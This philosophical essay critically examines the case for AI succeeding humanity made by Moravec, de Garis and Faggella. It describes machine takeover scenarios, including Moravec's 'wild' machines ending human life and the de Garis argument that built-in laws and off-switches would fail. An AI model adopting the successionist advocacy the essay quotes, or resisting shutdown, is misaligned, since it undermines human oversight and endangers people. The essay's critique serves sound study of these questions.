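# Moravec, de Garis and Faggella on whether AI should succeed humanity

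## Moravec: intelligent machines as humanity's children, 1988 to 1999

In debates about the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI), succession means AI replacing humanity as the most capable form of mind and the one in control, whether or not humans survive. Most of its defenders have been transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to change and surpass their own biology. The roboticist Hans Moravec defended succession in a 1988 book. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis and the writer Daniel Faggella have since developed their own versions of the idea.

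A person can expect succession but dread it, or accept it as tolerable or not worth fighting. A successionist goes further and thinks that succession would be good or that people should welcome it. Many people whom critics call successionists do not use the word for themselves.

Most successionists would welcome succession by AI only under certain conditions. Some are conditions on the successor, which are qualities the AI must have for succession to be good, such as consciousness. Others are conditions on the handover, which cover how succession must happen to be legitimate, for example with consent or without killing. A wise and happy machine that took power by massacre would meet the conditions on the successor but have no right to its position.

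### From genes to machines

Moravec ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. He had spent most of the 1970s trying to get a robot to cross a room. By 1979, his robot succeeded three times out of four, taking five hours to travel 90 feet.

Moravec's (1988) case for succession in *Mind Children* starts from heredity. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) counts about a billion useful bits in human DNA, which evolution needed some three billion years to select. Learning works faster, because an animal can change its behaviour without waiting for a new body. Culture is faster still, because one mind's discoveries pass to others through example, speech, print and lately machines. Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that humans now have two forms of heredity, and that the cultural one already holds far more information than the biological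 one.

Culture has so far needed human bodies to carry it, but Moravec expected machines to end that dependence. Machines do more of the work of sustaining culture every year, and once they can maintain, copy and improve themselves, it can pass from machine to machine without people. Human DNA, Moravec wrote, "will find itself out of a job". He also thought human bodies were poor carriers of culture. Protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, and most of what a person has learned dies with that person, while the genes live on in the children. Machines that learn human skills and share human goals would therefore be humanity's heirs, "the children of our minds".

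Everything before that last step is a forecast, which a reader could accept without being pleased by it. The idea that "we" are the culture, rather than the animals that produced it, makes the forecast good news. Moravec asserts this idea much more than he argues for it.

Moravec also moves from prediction to acceptance to advocacy within one paragraph of *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of his next book, *Robot*, which reached the shops in November 1998. He calls intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms. He says he is less alarmed than many by the thought that they could displace humans from existence, and a few lines later he urges people to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The passage is persuasive largely because it presents the machines as inevitable. If nobody can stop them, there seems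 little point in asking whether to want them. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for *Wired*, Moravec compares people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. Yet by his own account the boulder moves because firms profit from each advance and customers buy the product. These are choices, and predicting that people will make them does not show that they should.

### How much computing a brain needs

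For dates, Moravec needed to know how powerful a computer must be to do a brain's work. He started from the retina, the major part of the nervous system that scientists understood best. A million ganglion cells send its output down the optic nerve, each reporting about ten times a second on some spot, line or movement in its patch of the image. Computer-vision programs of the 1980s took about 100 instructions to produce one such report. The retina's work therefore comes to

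1,000,000 cells × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second,

which was about the power of a Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are small. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise multiplier and arrived at ten trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected supercomputers to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty, or around 2030.

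The multiplier is clearly uncertain. In chapter 3 of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) scaled by volume alone and got 100 trillion operations a second. But if computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, a tenfold error shifts the date by less than seven years, and Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that faster progress in hardware let him keep the date at about 2030 anyway. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, ahead of his forecast, but the general-purpose robots he had tentatively expected between 2000 and 2010 did not appear in that decade.

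A bigger doubt is whether more computing power leads to more ability. In a short exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked what evidence showed that AI was short of computing power. Researchers in slow-moving fields tended to say that they were short of knowledge, and if they were right, there was no particular reason for abilities to keep pace with hardware. Moravec replied that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them". The ethical argument can hold even if abilities lag behind hardware, since slower progress would only postpone the question of whether AI should succeed humanity.

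### The robot surgeon

It bothered Moravec that mind children do not give any particular living person a future. He wrote that long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it staring at ultra-intelligent machines that explained their discoveries in baby talk. In the essay *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he offered mind transfer as his remedy for "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken".

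In Moravec's thought experiment, a robot surgeon rests a hand full of instruments on the exposed brain of a fully conscious patient. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models how that layer behaves. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the layer's own signals with the program's output. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle tissue and moves down a layer. When the skull is empty, the abandoned body dies and the simulation wakes in a new body of the patient's choice, with the patient's train of thought unbroken throughout.

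Moravec concluded that a person is the pattern of processes in the body and brain, not the matter that carries it. He called this view pattern identity.

The mathematician Roger Penrose, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, was not reassured by the patient's calm. People might well fail to notice the loss of a small piece of cortex. With each further piece, less of the mind would remain to notice the loss, and awareness could disappear without the patient ever objecting. An accurate simulation will make the patient report "no difference" whether or not anyone still feels anything, so pressing the button cannot show whether the patient has survived or is gradually dying.

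In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker grants that a computer could support thought and consciousness but denies that the individual survives uploading. The type is preserved but the token is lost, much as a reprint is the same novel but a different copy. He thinks saving the type may be worth losing the token. Moravec's own remark that the program could run in several machines at once, giving two or more "versions of you", fits Walker's description rather well, because two machines in different places cannot both be the one patient.

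Even if pattern identity is true, it doesn't make robots in general "us". The surgeon checks every layer of the program against one patient's tissue, and that match is the only reason to say the patient survives. A robot built in a factory has no such match with anyone. If anything, pattern identity counts against treating such robots as "us", because if people are patterns, replacing them with unrelated machines loses every one of those patterns. Moravec partly concedes this when, just before introducing the surgeon, he remarks that robots "leave our question unanswered", the question being whether "you and I, personally" can share in what is coming.

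Moravec sometimes closes the gap by letting persons dissolve after the operation. Uploaded minds would trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences, and it would then hardly matter which of them had once been human. This puts robots and former humans on the same footing, but it gives up personal survival, which was the reason for the operation. He would do better to apply the idea to civilisation as a whole. Perhaps a culture is also a pattern, which machines could continue. That position is coherent, and he comes near it when he describes the intelligent robot as the point where "our cultural side can exist on its own". But the operation doesn't support it, and whether it holds for any actual machines depends on how much of the culture they keep. In the abstract of *The Universal Robot*, Moravec leaves the matter open, writing that, depending on one's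 point of view, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" (a phrase Faggella would later build on) or transformed itself into something new.

### A pension for the human race

Moravec's case depends on several conditions, though he never listed them. The machines must inherit human culture and values, since his reason for calling them children is that they do. Humans must live out their time in comfort. The machines must also be conscious, which he treats as a result of the engineering. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that a robot with rich models of itself and of others would have something very close to human consciousness. On the philosopher John Searle's view, a computer could simulate everything a brain does and experience nothing. If Searle is right, Penrose wrote, Moravec's future would hand the planet over to "insentient robots".

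Moravec planned for human comfort in detail. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes robots displacing human labour until the average working day would have to shrink to almost nothing. Wages would disappear while the owners of automated firms kept collecting dividends. He did not think most voters would tolerate this for long. They would tax the firms and distribute the money through something like social security, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. When Blair asked about greed and inequality, Moravec accepted that this was socialist redistribution, but he saw no alternative "despite my free-market reflexes", because no incentive could make people able to compete with the machines.

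Law would control the firms. Robots would have no vote, and engineers would build them to enjoy serving. Beneath its planning systems, each corporate mind would have simpler modules that determine what it finds desirable. People would write into these modules an elaborate version of the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, perhaps the entire body of company law. Antitrust clauses would break up firms that grew too large, and police clauses would require law-abiding firms to act together against a rogue firm. Humans could become machines if they gave up their legal standing, their income, their vote and their right to live on Earth. In return, they would get a severance payment large enough for a homestead in space.

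Platt objected that half of these laws existed to catch failures of the other half, and that the system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he said that crafting the laws well would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

Even if people got them right, the laws would guarantee human values only in the machines that Moravec expects to lose out. High taxes and dangerous experiments push the firms' research into space, and when a parent company on Earth fails, its space division carries on with nobody to tax it or vote on its programming. Moravec calls such machines, together with the emigrant ex-humans, "Exes". They redesign themselves as they please, their built-in laws matter less and less, and their neighbours are likely to eat any that fall behind. He expects most Exes to stay decent, because trustworthy beings find partners more easily and immortals have long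 memories. That may hold among equals, but a human has little to offer an Ex, which could keep an excellent reputation with its peers while treating humans as it liked. Yet Moravec states outright that the future belongs to these "wild" intelligences and that the "tame" ones will look after people only "for a while".

Moravec's account of what happens to humans grew darker when interviewers pressed him. In his 1991 account, the meek would inherit an Earth that had become a nature preserve paid for by the space economy. *Robots* (1999), a notice of *Robot* in The Futurist, mentions the preserve again and adds pets. He told Platt that the machines in space would eventually be tempted to use the planet, that he did not think humanity would "last long under these conditions", and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". Afterwards, he said, the machines, curious about their origins, could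 reconstruct the whole of human civilisation as a simulation by tracing atomic events backwards. Penrose had already called this idea, which also appears in *Mind Children*, a total misconception. He argued that no increase in computer power would make it possible and that nobody could know the physical state of the world accurately enough to begin.

### Weizenbaum, and the comparison with children

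Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a fierce critic of *Mind Children*. He had written ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and had fled Nazi Germany as a boy with his Jewish family. According to Platt, he complained that the book was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. He also accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview first published in German in 2000, Pörksen told Weizenbaum that he didn't see the purpose of the Nazi analogy.

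Weizenbaum answered that he did not consider Moravec a Nazi. He was concerned with what people learn to tolerate and had no interest in debating whether the machines were feasible. He argued that the worst crimes of the century became possible because the perpetrators denied their victims' humanity, as the Nazis did when they portrayed Jews as vermin. He thought the claim that a human being is only an information processor, which a robot could replace, erodes reverence for people in the same way and makes their end seem bearable.

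This goes too far as an accusation against Moravec. The image of vermin served to exclude people from moral concern, whereas Moravec wants to extend that concern to machines and give every human a pension. Nor does Weizenbaum show that comparing brains with computers has made anyone crueller. A milder version of his worry is easier to believe. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to parcel couriers, who have had to work faster because of the mere prospect of delivery robots. Weizenbaum also saw how Moravec's argument works. Moravec says he is not alarmed at the displacement of humans because he considers the machines our progeny, and without that description the loss is as large as it looks.

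His defence of the description came when Platt spoke of "our demise". Moravec rejected the word. The robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. (Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, took up the comparison again in the 2020s.)

The idea has some merit, because people already accept heirs who carry none of their genes, such as adopted children, and a teacher can see a pupil the same way. *Moravec's Mind Age*, a review of a draft of *Robot*, summarized the idea behind the earlier book: minds are what make us most distinctively human, so the children of our minds are our children in the more important sense.

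But parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and their children survive them. In Moravec's story, the machines themselves end human life, and people's biological children die too. Nobody would excuse a son who killed his parents, even swiftly and painlessly, on the grounds that he carried on the family.

Moravec's comparison of machines to children also assumes a resemblance that may not exist. A human child is born with fear, attachment, playfulness and the rest of the human emotional makeup, more or less whatever its parents do, which is partly why they can let it go its own way. A machine has only the traits that its makers and its later history give it, and Moravec expects that history to consist of self-redesign under competition. Weizenbaum told Pörksen that even a robot that looked and moved like a person would always be something different, because it would have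 a different history. Such machines need not be worse than people, but someone has to check whether they have inherited human values, and Moravec tends to assume they have because he thinks of them as children.

It is also unclear whose children the machines would be. Most people have some say in whether to become parents and how to raise their children. A few firms would be the parents of the mind children, but the whole species would make way for them. Moravec thought people would give their consent through the market, by choosing to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. None of those purchases is a decision about whether machines should succeed humanity. When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want any of this, Moravec answered that "they'll get used to it". De Garis, who also expected machines to surpass humans, thought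 those people would go to war over it.

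## De Garis: a war over whether to build superior machines, 1989 to 2008

Hugo de Garis worked on what he called artificial brains, first in Japan and later in Belgium, the United States and China. He had a computer make random changes to a network of artificial neurons, test each version and keep the ones that performed best, rather than designing the circuits by hand. He usually did not try to find out how the selected networks worked. He expected people to use the same method to build far more intelligent machines, which he called artilects, short for "artificial intellects". He thought people would fight the worst war in history over whether to build them.

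In a mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) compared de Garis's forecast with Moravec's, in which humanity retires quietly. In both, humanity's successors move into space. Moravec expected a calm period to follow, with the machines leaving Earth alone while their abilities matured. De Garis expected people on Earth to hunt down the builders, who would have to arm themselves as fast as they could. He treated objectors as a serious political force, whereas Moravec had assumed they would get used to the machines.

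### How the war entered the argument

At first, de Garis was not certain there would be a war. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that the politics of the next century would center on whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species, and called for a world conference on the question. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, also written in 1989, de Garis (1990) named the two sides "Cosmists", who would let artilects evolve as they wished, and "Terras", who would stop them. He foresaw a bitter and possibly military conflict, but he also considered ways to avoid it. A world government might impose a ban or a moratorium, though he wondered whether a permanent ban would neglect a "moral duty" to begin the next phase of evolution. Or the Cosmists might move to a distant planet, build their artilects there and accept the consequences, although he recognized that the artilects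 could come back.

By 2001 de Garis no longer believed that these ways of avoiding the war would work. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), the manuscript of his book, renames the Terras "Terrans" and replaces the distant planet with a secret base on an asteroid, where the war breaks out. The war kills billions of people, which he called "gigadeath". He also discussed Cyborgs, people who would add artilect components to their own brains, but he treated them mostly as a complication and counted them with the Cosmists. The book came out in 2005. A short version for a 2008 conference, also called *The Artilect War*, gives the Cyborgs their own section and has the war begin with a Terran coup. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reports that de Garis expected the subject to be mainstream by 2014. The Lifeboat Foundation describes a 2026 event at which he was still debating whether the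 war was inevitable.

### Counting bit flips

De Garis says that artilects could be trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. The claim comes from a comparison of switching speeds. For the brain, de Garis multiplies the number of neurons by the connections each one makes and by the signals each connection can carry:

10^11 neurons × 10^4 connections × 10 bits a second = 10^16 bits a second.

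He estimated the machine's speed by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until a single atom could store one bit. He expected this by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand contains roughly 10^24 atoms. If each could switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the object would process 10^39 bits a second, which he rounded up to 10^40. A machine the size of an asteroid would process 10^52. The handheld machine would be 10^24 times faster than a brain, and the asteroid-sized one 10^36 times faster. In 2001 he had put the asteroid-sized machine at 10^55, but lowering the figure by a factor of a thousand did not change his argument.

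The forecast for 2020 failed, as computer memory that year still used a great many atoms for every bit. Even if such hardware had arrived on schedule, it would not have proved his point. A count of bit flips measures how fast the parts of a machine change state, and it would be the same if they changed at random. De Garis himself notes that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to 10^16 bits a second and were "far from being intelligent". He expected neuroscience to supply what was missing. That may be a reasonable hope, but it makes his argument depend on neuroscience rather than on the number of atoms.

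A machine that is 10^24 times faster is also not necessarily 10^24 times more intelligent. If it looks ahead through a series of yes-or-no choices by checking every possibility, each further choice doubles the work, so the extra speed lets it look only about 80 choices further. On other problems the extra speed would help far more, so the gain in intelligence depends on the problem.

Even a machine somewhat better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would raise the question of succession. These numbers matter because de Garis also uses them to judge what an artilect is worth.

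### The Cosmist case

Cosmists begin from the scale of the universe. People live for about eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars, and human concerns look petty by comparison. An artilect could live indefinitely, travel between the stars and understand things no human brain can. De Garis called Cosmism a "scientist's religion". He dismissed the traditional religions as superstition, but he felt the craving behind them and thought that building artilects could satisfy it.

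His other arguments give reasons to expect artilects but not to welcome them. He argues that people are too curious to resist building them, that the artificial-brain industry will be too big to stop, and that neither the American nor the Chinese military will let the other get ahead.

He comes closer to such a reason with a story about an extraterrestrial who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that complex life can never evolve, which means no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. De Garis thinks this would plainly be a tragedy, although the rise of complex life was "no picnic for the bacteria", and he thinks that refusing to build artilects would be a tragedy of the same kind. The story shows that a world can lose something by never getting past an early stage, but not that anyone may sacrifice the early inhabitants, since bacteria survived the rise of complex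 life and, as far as anybody knows, have no hopes or plans to lose.

The appeal to size has a similar weakness. If people are insignificant because the universe is indifferent to them, then artilects are insignificant too. Their value would have to come from what they experience, understand or do. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) instead claims that one true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion (10^36) human beings, so failing to build it would be a greater tragedy than human extinction. His comparison of switching speeds produces numbers of this sort, and he gives no other basis for the figure. Measuring worth that way would also make a supercomputer of 2008 worth about as much as a person.

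In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books about robotics and AI. The believer feels alienated from the world, longs for a heavenly new one, and expects to enter it in a purified body. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci attributes the belief in transcendent machines to the influence of such religious ideas. Much of *The Artilect War* fits the apocalyptic pattern. De Garis calls Earth a prison, imagines immortal beings in the heavens, and describes a terrible war before their triumph. But unlike those apocalypses, the book offers the faithful no place in the new world. De Garis expects to die in his bed before the artilects arrive, and the Cosmists who build them may be the first people they kill. A belief with religious roots can still be true, but Geraci's pattern may explain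 why de Garis so readily treats awe as an argument.

### The Terran and Cyborg cases

Terrans oppose building artilects because the machines might come to see humans as pests, or care no more about them than people care about the mosquitoes they swat. Nobody could rule this out in advance, because engineers who evolve a machine do not understand its workings, and an artilect would go on changing itself. In 1990, de Garis was already worried that an artilect's "moral circuits" might change until it felt no sympathy for people.

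Moravec had wanted to build laws into his robots. De Garis thought this naive, since random changes could disable such laws and a clever enough machine could remove them. He also doubted that an off-switch would work. Turning off a machine spread across a network that the economy depends on would be ruinous, and a machine that could offer a cure for cancer would find somebody willing to disconnect the switch. These objections apply to any machine that its makers choose for its performance without understanding how it works, whether or not it was evolved.

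Terrans also fear what is alien, and de Garis discusses this fear at surprising length. They would be horrified to see their children turn into something they could not recognise. He treats the fear as a political fact, whether or not it is well founded.

Cyborgs want to become gods themselves rather than watch others build them. They add that if everyone became an artilect, there would be nobody left to fight. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds a similar view. According to WBUR's *Rise of the Machines* (2005), he expects computer intelligence to surpass human intelligence and then merge with it within a few decades, and he welcomes this. When de Garis and Kurzweil appeared in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*, de Garis called Kurzweil the optimist and himself the pessimist.

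De Garis replies that people would convert at different rates and that many would refuse. With an implant of a few cubic centimetres, the human brain would contribute only about a trillionth of a trillionth of the total processing. Terrans would think that a mother who gave her baby such an implant had killed the child and replaced it with an "artilect in human disguise". De Garis thinks his own old self would likewise be lost if he became an artilect, so he might as well build one from scratch and think of it as his child. Moravec also compares such machines to children, but unlike de Garis he hopes for personal survival.

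De Garis's reply to Kurzweil is half right. A merger removes the division between humans and machines only if everyone joins, and those who decline would still have to live with the result. But different rates of change need not lead to killing, and de Garis needs the rest of his argument to show that they would.

### From alarm to war

De Garis called the logic of the war "relentless". It has four steps, and none of them is as firm as that.

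De Garis's scenario starts with public alarm. Household robots improve with every model, their owners notice that the robots are catching up with humans, political parties form around the issue, and a fanatical fringe begins to sabotage factories and assassinate executives. In the manuscript, most people tolerate the machines until something goes badly wrong (de Garis suggests a robot that poisons its owners), and then demand a ban. One of his readers objected that machines might go from modest to overwhelming before anyone had organised, and de Garis agreed that there would then be no artilect war. He called this interval the "climbing time" and thought that less than about five years would be too short. The "relentless" logic therefore depends on a guess about the speed of progress. De Garis expected the climb to take at least ten years and probably decades, but admitted that he might be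 wrong.

De Garis next argues that Terrans must act before artilects exist, because they could defeat Cosmists, who are human, but not artilects. That is a good reason to act early, but it supports a treaty or laboratory inspections just as well as a massacre. He expects a ban to be incomplete at first, because a country such as Japan might refuse to give up a leading industry. Yet in the manuscript he goes on to predict that every country will probably adopt Terran policies. By then his Cosmists are a few hundred fugitives on an asteroid, and they can threaten Earth only because he supposes that they have invented a superior weapon, perhaps a plague of microscopic machines.

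The third step is a Terran first strike. In the 2008 version, Terrans seize a world government and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million, but the Cosmists have followed the Terran debate and are ready. If each side knows the other can retaliate, however, both have a reason to hold back. De Garis likens the stand-off to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, but that comparison fits poorly with an inevitable war, since those two countries never went to war with each other.

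The last step is the death toll, which de Garis extrapolates from a graph of past wars: about 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The Second World War came some 130 years after the Napoleonic Wars and killed 50 to 100 times as many people. Another 130 years at the same rate leads to the 2070s and to between 2.5 and 10 billion dead, so his arithmetic is correct. But three selected wars are not enough to establish a law. The graph leaves out the six decades before his paper, when weapons grew far deadlier and no war came near the toll of the Second World War. At most, it could suggest how many people would die in a great war, not whether there will be one. Nuclear arsenals are better evidence that such a war could kill billions.

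The manuscript also lists eight ways humanity might escape. In one, the artilects lose interest in Earth and leave. De Garis finds this plausible but rejects it because Terran leaders would never accept the risk of waiting to see. He rejects others on the list for much the same reason. His prediction of war depends on Terrans being willing to kill millions of people to remove any risk of extinction, however small, but governments have lived with the dangers of nuclear weapons for decades without killing the physicists.

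### Staking other people's lives

De Garis wrote that "publicly I'm Terran" and "privately I'm Cosmist." He would have been proud to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, but was horrified that he might be the father of gigadeath. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he asked in print whether his work made him a monster. When critics called him a hypocrite for building what he warned against, he answered that he did want artilects, but that humanity should hear about them in time to stop them if it chose. Meanwhile, he argued, the early machines would be too useful to give up.

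De Garis often asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, in the 2008 wording "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe humanity out. He had expected about one in ten to say yes, but the votes came out near 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. He suspected that people were voting at random because the question was unfamiliar, so he made his talks more frightening and strengthened the Terran arguments against building them, but the split stayed about even.

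This result is curious, but it is weak evidence. De Garis doesn't say how many people voted, those who go to hear a builder of artificial brains are hardly typical, and a vote at the end of a lecture commits no one to anything. He takes the even split as a sign of how bitter the war will be, yet he also predicts that most people will side with the Terrans once the danger feels real. If he is right about that, the votes are a poor guide to the future conflict. They also don't amount to consent, since roughly half the audience voted no.

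The most serious Terran complaint, which de Garis calls "Cosmist inconsideration", is about consent. A mountaineer who risks death for a summit risks mostly their own life, but Cosmists would risk everyone's. That danger would remain even if the Cosmists moved to an asteroid, because the artilects could return.

People impose some risks on each other without asking, for example by driving or flying aircraft over houses. Such risks are tolerable when they are small and roughly known, the people exposed to them share the benefits, and the law can limit the activity and compensate victims. Artilects meet none of these conditions. De Garis doubts that anyone could calculate the risk. The greatest benefits would go to the artilects and the people in awe of them, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate.

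De Garis states this complaint forcefully but never answers it. He wrote that he would "just have to learn to live with this horrific moral dilemma" of the possibility that his work might cost billions of lives. He claims that an artilect is worth more than humanity, but even a very good result does not give one group the right to gamble with the lives of another. He also says that artilects are probably inevitable, which is a weak excuse from someone who is helping to build them. He sincerely warns people of the risk, but he does not ask whether they accept it. He does say that humanity should be free to refuse. But when he imagines himself as a Cosmist leader after a worldwide ban, he plans to form a secret society and continue the work in space. He presents this as speculation, not advice, but he never says that a refusal would bind the Cosmists, and without that humanity has no real choice.

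The complaint also does not justify his Terrans' first strike. They appeal to self-defence, as when someone shoots a burglar who has begun killing the family. But self-defence normally requires an immediate threat and no milder way to stop it, and a first strike is meant to come before the threat is immediate. The people it kills have not consented to anything either, so lack of consent strongly supports a ban on artilects but does not support a purge.

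De Garis requires even less of the artilects than of their builders. He thinks that copying nature closely enough would probably make them conscious, but he does not make consciousness, kindness or an interest in what humans have valued a condition for building them. He asks what an artilect would produce to match Beethoven's Ninth, and answers that people are too dumb to know. If he is right, people also can't know that it would be worth dying for. Faggella, who also wants minds greater than human ones, tries to say what such a mind would have to be like to deserve to take humanity's place.

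## Faggella: what would make a successor worthy, 2023 to 2026

Daniel Faggella founded Emerj, an AI research and publishing firm, and has interviewed nearly a thousand leaders in the field, according to Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. Since 2023 he has argued that the purpose of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, devoted a segment of its podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024) to the idea.

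On his podcast, The Trajectory, Faggella asks guests which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. (A posthuman intelligence descends from humans or was made by them, but is not human in body or mind.) Most episodes are named after the guest. Faggella billed *Joscha Bach*, with the cognitive scientist, as the sixth and final episode on worthy successors. He then changed his mind, and *Benjamin Bratton*, with the philosopher of technology, was the thirtieth.

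Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in 1991, but neither he nor de Garis appears on the reading lists that accompany Faggella's interviews with Bach and Bratton. The closest thing to a forerunner on those lists is *Novacene*, a 2019 book in which the scientist James Lovelock welcomed hyperintelligent machines as the next stage of life on Earth.

### The torch and the horseshoe crab

In his essay *A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI*, Faggella describes an entity that exceeds all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value", as quoted in Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. The word "subsequently" makes moral value a consequence of the other three qualities. This claim needs an argument, because a virus can be good at surviving without having any value in itself.

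Faggella has also defined a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence that one would gladly see determine the future of life in humanity's place. A being could meet either of the two definitions without meeting the other. People might not want a being that surpassed them in every way to be in charge, and they might gladly accept one that was merely charming.

Faggella compares humanity to a torch and life to the flame it carries. Because torches burn out, he thinks the important thing is to pass on the flame. He told Sutner's podcast that "keeping the torch of life alive" would mean a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies or perhaps escape into other dimensions. In *Brian Thomas Swimme*, his guest, a cosmologist, also treats humanity as one expression of a larger creative process, not the center of value.

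Faggella uses the image of a torch where Moravec compared the machines to children. Children are supposed to take after their parents, so Moravec had to hope that the machines would inherit human values. Faggella doesn't have to show any such inheritance, because a flame doesn't have to resemble the torch. But much of what people care about, such as their grandchildren, their language and their friends, belongs to the torch and may not be passed on with the flame. The image also gives no reason to want humanity gone, since a torch keeps burning after it lights another.

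Faggella uses the horseshoe crab, an animal that has changed little in hundreds of millions of years, to argue that a successor could be better than humanity. A crab can feed, mate and avoid predators. Humans can do all that and also love, compose music and study the stars. If an ancient crab had halted evolution because it thought crab life was good enough, nearly everything that people value would never have existed. In Faggella's view, someone who insists that minds must stop at the human level is making the same mistake. He argues that because AI will have greater powers than humans, it will reach goods as far above human ones as human goods are above the crab's.

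This is a better argument than de Garis's story about the bacteria, because it concerns what a mind can experience and do rather than how fast it processes bits. It supports the claim that humans probably haven't found everything worth having, but it doesn't show that greater powers bring higher goods. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic and gains nothing from it. Human life ranks above a crab's because it includes a richer inner life, and greater powers would bring an AI higher goods only if it had an inner life too.

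Even then, it would not follow that the AI counts for more than people do. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether beings with vastly greater powers of reason, or a greater capacity for friendship, play and creative work, might deserve superhuman moral consideration. He thinks the moral theories behind this idea probably ought to take an egalitarian form, which weakens the inference from having more of some quality to having higher standing. People differ a great deal in how well they reason and how much they enjoy life, but few would conclude that a brilliant, cheerful person's life counts for more than a slow, gloomy one's. If the same holds above the human level, a superior AI would be humanity's moral equal and could claim respect and perhaps a share of power, but not the right to replace humanity.

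### Sentience and autopoiesis

In June 2025, Faggella held a symposium on worthy successors in a San Francisco mansion, with about a hundred guests. He told them that a worthy successor must have two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. Consciousness here means sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined "autopoiesis" in the 1970s for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts. Faggella stretches the word to cover a being's ability to evolve and open up new powers and experiences.

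He calls these powers potentia, a term he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. Potentia covers everything that enables a being to persist and act, so a crab's shell is part of it, and so are a bird's wings and human language. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Shapiro, a critic who once held similar views, glosses the term as "the spark of life". That misses what it does for Faggella. A spark is either there or not, whereas a being can have more or less potentia, which lets him put the crab, the human and the AI on one scale. (It is not obvious that a single scale can compare a shell with a language.)

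An AI could run laboratories, invent new materials and settle other planets without experiencing anything. It would pass Faggella's test of autopoiesis, because it has enormous potentia and keeps adding to it, but it would fail on sentience. If it replaced humanity, the universe would fill with activity that was good for nobody. Faggella's test therefore rules it out as a successor, though it might still be an excellent tool for living people.

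An AI could be conscious and content, and stay exactly as it is for a billion years. It would have experiences, and it would be autopoietic in the biologists' sense, since it keeps itself going. Only Faggella's wider sense of the word would exclude it. He could give two reasons for excluding it. One is that a mind that never learns anything new will sooner or later meet a danger it can't handle, and the flame will go out. That is sound, but it makes novelty useful only as a means of survival. The other is the crab argument, that the contented AI would miss all the goods still undiscovered. This would not persuade someone who thinks happiness is the only good, so long as the AI is as happy as a mind can be.

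Humans have both traits, since they are conscious and have developed new powers throughout their existence. People may be able to use these traits to judge which machines would be fit to succeed them, but the case for letting those machines replace them depends on the AI having much more of both traits, and so depends again on the crab argument.

### Bowing out

Faggella does not expect humanity to last long after AGI arrives. He told Sutner that humanity would most likely "fade out", and that the bigger question was whether this would happen in a friendly way or a bad one. He doubted that people would have much control over it but thought they might try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Moravec used almost the same words when he urged people to bow out once they could no longer contribute.

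This is a weak condition on the handover because it only expresses a hope that the end will be gentle, and nobody may have agreed to even a gentle end. It is also unclear what "friendly" would include. Koetsier and Faggella discussed the possibility of posthuman bliss in advanced simulations. Humanity could fade out without anyone suffering if each person chose to enter such a simulation, but a machine that put people there because they were in the way would be removing them by force, even if the simulations were pleasant.

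He is firmer about how AGI should come about. In San Francisco he called the race to build it reckless and warned that humanity may not be ready for what it is making. This sets him apart from accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. It is consistent with his remark that people will have little control. They may have little once AGI exists, but until then firms and governments decide what to build and when.

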